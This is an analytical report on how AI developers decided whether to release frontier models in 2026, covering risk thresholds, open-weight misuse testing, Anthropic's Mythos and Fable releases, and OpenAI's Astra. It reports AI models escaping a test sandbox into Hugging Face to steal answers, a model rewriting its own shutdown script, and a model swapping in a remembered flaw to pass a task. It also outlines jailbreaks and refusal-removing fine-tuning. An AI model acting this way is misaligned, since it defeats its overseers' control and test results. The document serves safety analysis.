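The worked example uses only the average harm per month. It therefore treats a steady stream of small frauds that does 3 units of harm a month the same as a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a disaster that does 3,000 units.

In practice, the frauds and the rare disaster are very different. The developer would soon notice the frauds and could check its estimate. With the rare disaster, there is about a 99% chance that nothing happens in ten months, and the release then appears to have brought 100 units of benefit and no harm. If the true chance of disaster were ten times higher, at one in 100 a month, there would still be about a 90% chance that nothing happened. Yet the average harm would be 30 units a month, and the release would be worth −200 instead of 70. The developer could not reliably tell from pre-release tests or ten quiet months which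 chance was the true one.

The average also leaves out who bears the loss. The company and its users get most of the benefit, while the victims of a pandemic would include many people who had never used the model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that many regulators in other industries set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill several people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the likelihood that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

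Koessler and colleagues think calculating harm over 12 months may suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they warn that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If it does, a calculation that stops after 12 months would miss most of the harm.

### Fixed limits compared with costs and benefits

A company that uses a fixed risk threshold decides in advance how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that a release not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a certain amount. A company that uses cost-benefit reasoning instead adds up the expected benefits and harms of each option, without any such limit, and picks the option with the best total, as in the worked example.

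The main advantage of a threshold is that the company sets it before it knows how much money depends on the result. Koessler and colleagues argue that this can stop companies from deciding in hindsight that whatever risk they found was acceptable. A company can also apply the same limit to hacking and biology, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one.

A risk threshold works only as well as the company's estimate of the risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and estimates of very rare events are poor in any field. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates, because a low estimate lets the release go ahead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies break an attack into steps and ask separate experts to judge each one.

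Cost-benefit reasoning relies on the same poor estimates and adds the problem of valuing the benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, borrowed from aviation a ratio of benefit to risk that used company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it captures little of the value of a scientific discovery. A large enough estimate of the benefit could also justify almost any risk. But unlike a simple limit, cost-benefit reasoning can compare releasing now with releasing in two months when the risk of each is below the limit.

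Some industries combine the two approaches. In Britain's nuclear industry, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require companies to reduce risks between such limits until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means until the cost of reducing them further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics say this rule is vague and stifles innovation.

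An AI developer could use the same structure. If it refused to accept more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, it would reject the model with a one-in-1,000 monthly chance, however large the benefit. For a model whose risk was below that limit, the developer would still have to do the two months of work in the example, which cut the harm by 9 units a month and lost only 20 units of benefit.

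Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. This is sensible for deciding when a model needs safeguards, but less helpful once a model has crossed the threshold, because the company must then judge whether the risk that remains with safeguards is acceptable. A firm upper limit on risk seems most useful then, even though the risk estimate is rough. A company that can't show its model is below the limit could at least defer the release.

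### If a rival will release anyway

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what other models already pose. A developer that expects a rival to release something similar may argue that its own marginal risk is small.

There is a good case for release in this situation, because attackers will have a comparable model whatever the developer does, so withholding this one would prevent little harm. If the developer holds back, its customers, including those who defend computer systems, may move to a rival with weaker safeguards. The developer may also fall behind in safety research, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its promise to pause.

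But every developer can use this argument. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully claim that withholding its own model would prevent no harm, even though withholding all four could prevent all of it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because each expects the others to.

Small increases in danger also compound. If each new release is only 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, 12 releases in a row will more than triple the danger.

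A rival's expected release is also different from one that has already happened. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Suppose the rival in the worked example releases its model after five months. The developer's own model is then responsible for all of the harm before that release and a quarter of it afterwards. If we count the full benefit throughout, releasing now gives 39 units and waiting two months gives 85.75. Waiting is therefore better by almost 47 units, compared with only 8.5 when the rival's model was already out.

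Holding back a release might also influence others. GovAI's analysis argues that a real pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that the company considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act. A report that admits a high risk while defending a deployment won't have the same effect. But the analysis also supports honesty about competition, because a company that can get out of a promise to pause by showing that its marginal risk is small has a reason to understate that risk.

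The argument for releasing a model is fairly strong when a comparable model with weak safeguards is already available, but much weaker when the developer only predicts that one will be.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised about competitors

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. The rival must have developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must also be able to "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", so a forecast isn't enough. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area of capability, but only if it meets these conditions:

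- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate this.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it doesn't require much if the rival has almost none. The judgement about overall risk could be more demanding, though OpenAI makes that judgement. Competitors can also affect a decision without this clause, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that step.

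Anthropic's current policy has separate commitments for three situations. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
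| There is strong evidence that all competitors that have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

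Neither promise to delay covers the hardest case, in which a reckless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it might still pause in that case. If it goes ahead while considering the risk from the whole industry high, and relies partly on its own marginal risk being low, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how this affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Normally, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it themselves.

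Anthropic's earlier policies also had an escape clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was on track to pass one of its thresholds imminently without equivalent measures. This version was easier to use than OpenAI's clause, which requires the competitor to have acted already.

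### Open weights and the gpt-oss study

A developer can partly correct most of these decisions later, but not a decision to publish a model's weights. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring 10 units of benefit and do 3 units of harm each month, but there is a one-in-five chance that the monthly harm will be 30. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can notice the problem after a month and withdraw the model. Over 12 months, the release is then worth 0.8 × 84 − 0.2 × 20 = 63.2 units on average. If the developer has published the weights, the harm continues all year, and the average falls to 0.8 × 84 − 0.2 × 240 = 19.2. People can also keep using their copies long after the year ends.

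Since users can retrain a model they have downloaded, the developer has to estimate what an attacker could turn it into.

OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

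*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers used the company's own training methods to play the part of an attacker misusing an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had good technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused, which did little damage to its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to solve problems that experts had helped write. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises in breaking into computer systems.

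The biological training made a large difference on some tests. On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version would not have shown this. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

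Training the model for hacking achieved little. The original model had never refused these exercises, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but less so for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

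The researchers compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It was generally better at biology than the open-weight models they tested, but on most tests at least one of those models already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company published the weights.

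In some ways, the study exaggerated the danger of gpt-oss relative to other open-weight models. For example, the researchers didn't retrain those models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The study may also have missed some of the danger of gpt-oss, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and an attacker might find better methods years later. The comparison with o3 is only as reassuring as OpenAI's judgement that o3, which had outscored most expert virologists, was below High.

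Because OpenAI could do little after releasing gpt-oss, it gave more weight than before to how the model compared with existing ones. This comparison is reasonable as an extra test, but it would be a bad substitute for assessing how dangerous the model is in itself. Wallace and colleagues warn that if companies look only at marginal risk, a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any single large step.

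### Open-weight decisions in 2026

Releasing weaker models is less disputed. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. The decision is harder for models near the frontier, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues should be released in tiers.

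In July 2026, Thinking Machines assessed its Inkling models with a method much like OpenAI's. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their most harmful abilities. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, because it did not think it was enough to show that Inkling was no more capable than those models.

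For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, for example by offering monitored access or fine-tuning on its own servers before publishing the weights. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company could then learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, released a summary of its policy on December 3, 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model now needs one approval for use on DeepSeek's servers, where filters can be applied, and another for the release of its weights. When the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the server filters and 12% of the time with them. That test concerned loss of control rather than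 misuse, but people who download the weights don't get the filters in either case.

程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the three tiers that DeepSeek applies separately to hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them after its ordinary safety assessment |
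| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses how close the risk is to a red line, tests the model without outside filters, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The analysis must also show a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, which are hard to find. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest.

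DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, which could allow the gradual increase that Wallace and colleagues warned about. A model at L2 today could fall to L1 in six months because someone else had published a stronger one, and DeepSeek could then release it without the red-line analysis. But DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, which might reveal the trend. For L3 models, much depends on the size of the required safety margin, and 程 says the whole industry has yet to solve the problem of measuring it.

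## Why did Anthropic restrict, release and then postpone its strongest models?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic kept one model from the public, released a successor with stronger safeguards, withdrew it under a government order, restored it, and then held back newer models. Hacking was the main danger for most of this period.

### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Anthropic's earlier models were fairly good at finding vulnerabilities but could rarely turn them into exploits. Claude Mythos Preview could do both, which was one of the company's main reasons for restricting it, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

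*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next best model at the time. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. When the researchers had it write exploits for those flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

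In another test, the researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and got no further. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on most existing tests, so the researchers had it look for previously unknown flaws in real software, since it could not have memorised these in training. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, gave the model a short prompt asking for a vulnerability, and left it to work. Copies of the model examined different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

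The oldest flaw the model found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash OpenBSD machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

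Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit and had a working one by the next morning. This anecdote has no comparison group, but it is directly relevant to uplift because few people without that training could have written an exploit themselves.

The model had limits. For example, it found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines but could not turn it into a working exploit. Outsiders couldn't check most of the results in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of these flaws, Anthropic instead published hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that will let outsiders confirm later what it had found.

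### Who got access in April

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to organisations in a defensive programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners joined, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

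Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Carlini and colleagues expected models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders could fix bugs before shipping code. But they worried that attackers might gain more during the transition if AI developers released such models carelessly. Restricting access would give defenders a head start before other companies had similar models.

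Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the models' most dangerous outputs. It intended to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

Better safeguards would have changed the April decision, and a weaker result on exploits might have changed it too. If Mythos Preview had been good at finding flaws but as poor as Opus 4.6 at exploiting them, Anthropic would have had much less reason to treat the two models differently.

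### What the defenders fixed

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

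Progress on open-source software was much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported about 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities.

These figures make the patching look somewhat worse than it was. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

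The head start therefore helped companies that could fix their own code more than it helped anyone who relied on software with few maintainers. Giving more organisations access to the model would have made the bottleneck in fixing that software worse unless they also helped write the patches.

Anthropic nevertheless had good reasons to widen access. On June 2, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, once each met its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

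### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the first model of this class to the public on June 9, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic used two names for the same model, with different safeguards for each. Claude Fable 5 was the public version. Claude Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Glasswing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

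When someone asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), slightly overstates the effect, because Fable 5 still had the ability and the safeguards had to detect each request that would use it.

Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, although some customers disliked this. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

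Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) sets out the standard behind the release. The company did not think any developer could stop every jailbreak. It wanted narrow jailbreaks to be of little use and universal ones to be very hard to find, with monitoring to catch whatever got through. If a universal jailbreak had been found with little effort before launch, the model would have failed that standard and Anthropic should have delayed the release.

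The timing is hard to explain. On June 2, one week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the robust safeguards that general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. By then, testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks. Anthropic may have meant that it had not finished testing them, but readers would reasonably have concluded that a release was further away.

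Anthropic also released Fable 5 before defenders had finished patching. Less than three weeks earlier, about 455 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported still had no known patch. The argument for the release therefore rested mainly on the model's safeguards, so any serious doubt about them would call the whole decision into question.

### The government's order

That doubt arose within three days. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government had not ordered a shutdown for Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make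 sure it complied.

A legal note on Mondaq describes this as the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which this method found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

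Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, and the government may have known more than the company's account includes. But if the account is accurate, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. A recall would have been better justified if someone had shown that the method also produced exploits that weaker models couldn't write.

The case also showed how hard it is to separate defence from attack, since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable came back, and argued that this was impossible. He thought Anthropic could either let such requests through or remove much of Fable's ability to write code.

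He is right that no filter can separate the two kinds of work perfectly. A developer can still treat them differently, for example by allowing repairs while blocking requests for working exploits, or by asking for identification before a user scans large amounts of code. Attackers could still get some useful information, so whether these measures count as a fix depends on how much risk the government will accept.

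The government relaxed the restrictions in two stages. In late June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the concern was who could use the model.

On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for either model. The order had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on July 1. In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026).

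Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. This is a strong argument against treating any jailbreak as enough for a recall, but a weaker defence of Fable 5, because a more dangerous model should have to meet a higher standard.

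Anthropic later loosened some restrictions for ordinary users. Like Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 passed flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, but it did so less often, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In October, the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for stronger hacking abilities and less blocking. The program now has three levels of access, and Glasswing's members moved into one of them.

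### The delays disclosed in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay calling for laws to slow frontier AI development. In it, he disclosed delays at three stages.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Improved classifiers |
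| Full internal use of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Progress on that work |
| Pretraining of its next model | It wanted better security for the weights and better alignment | At least six weeks' delay, from November to January, and longer if progress is unsatisfactory |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, before the company trains it further to be useful and safe. Alignment means getting a model to act in line with human intentions and values.

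Some news reports treated these delays as one. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But the passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) applies them to pretraining. The January review is also about when pretraining starts. A model that has not begun pretraining by January is far from release, whereas the release pause affects models Anthropic had already planned to launch.

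Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused" general release, so the pause began before he announced it. The finding that led to the pause is consistent with the October results from Anvil, Anthropic's automated red team. Those results also make it less reassuring that testers found no universal jailbreak before the June launch.

The finding also matters for the models already on sale, which rely on misuse classifiers too. Anthropic could consistently argue that those models need less protection because they are less capable. To make that argument convincing, it would have to show how well its classifiers perform on each model and what level of performance it requires.

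According to Amodei, the training delay was precautionary and no safety or security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is a fairly short time to improve both alignment and security against skilled thieves, so the January review matters more than the original six weeks.

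### Was the danger exaggerated for publicity?

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how powerful the product is. Some researchers made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, and the Mythos announcement was open to the same criticism. A draft of Anthropic's announcement had leaked early. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and quotes the draft's warning about coming models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

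The evidence for the danger is much better than it was for GPT-2, because organisations outside Anthropic could check for themselves what Mythos Preview could do. Mozilla shipped fixes for 271 flaws, and the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws Anthropic had reported. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

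Some early figures made the model look more accurate than later ones did, though. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. About 9% were not real vulnerabilities, and only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. That still left 1,094 confirmed serious flaws, far too many for the claims about the model to have been empty publicity.

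Anthropic's emphasis also changed with its interests. In April it stressed how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was, and in June that other models could do what the jailbreak had shown. Both claims can be true, because the April claim was mainly about building exploits and the June one about finding a few simple bugs. But either announcement alone would have given readers a one-sided view.

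The November delays drew a similar suspicion. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the training pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, replied that the company was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. A third thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

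Moving staff is harder to explain as publicity. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. But this doesn't show that Anthropic lost anything by pausing training. To check that, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic had planned to use its computers in November and December, and how it used them.

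### Did Glasswing favour large firms?

The launch partners, which included some of the richest companies in the world, got a powerful security tool before their smaller competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was giving early access to its own business partners.

The security argument for choosing these companies is still quite good. Billions of people use their software, so an attack on one of them could harm far more people than an attack on a small firm. They can also fix their own code quickly. Glasswing also extended beyond large companies. Anthropic included open-source maintainers from the start and later added many others, including suppliers to hospitals and utilities.

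Anthropic's support for open source was less generous. It donated $4 million, or roughly $1,000 for each of the nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws it expected its scan to confirm. The donations were not meant to pay for every repair, and maintainers could also get help from the model. Still, Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits for using the model. By May, however, the main shortage was of people to check and fix the flaws the model had found.

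Anthropic would have answered the charge of favouritism better by giving maintainers more money than by adding partners. The application process it expanded in October is also fairer than choosing partners privately, as long as small firms and independent researchers can qualify in practice.

### Self-interest and the share price

Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Amodei announced the delays eleven days later, and Nolan reported that the shares then rose about 7% when the market opened.

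The rise is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little or would reduce the risk of lawsuits and regulation, or they may have reacted to something else. But the rise makes it harder to treat the announcement as a sacrifice, because a company that gains from announcing a delay has given less proof of its sincerity than one that loses a fifth of its value and goes ahead with the delay anyway.

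In the first half of 2026, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, called for the industry to slow down, then released a model of that class and filed to go public. The Next Web called this a paradox. The June release is the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic acted out of self-interest, because the company had so recently said that the necessary safeguards were undeveloped. But Anthropic had also paid for extensive testing, and it limited the version with fewer safeguards to vetted users even though a wider release would probably have brought in more money.

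Amodei replies to such charges with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". When a successful company adopts a safety practice, it can attract recruits and customers who care about that practice, which pushes competitors to copy it. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also accepts that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

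Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but writes that at other times it doesn't. His main objection is that Anthropic's idea of top safety standards is "still woefully inadequate". If so, competitors that copied its safeguards would still be unsafe, and would also have to keep up with a faster company. This objection holds even if Anthropic's motives are entirely good.

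Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made proposals for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. He suggests that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. On its own, Anthropic has so far agreed only to try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest delay he recommends for everyone. A longer wait would hurt the company more if its competitors didn't have to wait too, which is a fair reason to want a law.

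## How did OpenAI come to release a model it rated Critical for hacking?

OpenAI faced much the same problem as Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and resolved it faster. On August 7, it warned that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached its Critical threshold for hacking, which means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI deferred the release for about four weeks. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and two days later released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards that let only a small group of testers use the most advanced hacking abilities.

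### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking exercises with their safeguards reduced, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Willison recounts that the models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report traces the escape to an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages. Agents had already compromised Artifactory in early July, causing an outage.

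Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Astra was not involved in the break-in, but its test results worried OpenAI a few weeks later. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that OpenAI also told the US government it planned to delay the release.

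OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons. Two of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The dates and reasons below come from OpenAI's August 18 account and September 1 update.

| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Item by item, after a review |
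| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some training of Astra | Securing its training systems after the break-in | After two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | The August 7 finding | As each piece of work met the rules; much was still paused on August 18 |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for a future version of Astra | Better security and more evidence that the models behave as intended | August 28 |

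The two-week pause was therefore separate from the delay to Astra's release. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new rules used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the work.

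Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, but three months later it also delayed training.

### What Astra could do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. This is OpenAI's most striking test result, but also one of its least informative. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets the flawed code, a short description and the fix, and has five attempts to build an exploit. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for an exploit that lets it run any code in the program.

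Memory probably helped Astra score 100% on the first set. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from its training and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. The two sets use different scoring, so the drop from 100% doesn't measure how much memory helped, but the second result is better evidence of what Astra can do with a flaw it hasn't seen. While working on this set, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

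The expert-led tests came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts were allowed to supervise for safety and check results, but not to suggest ideas.

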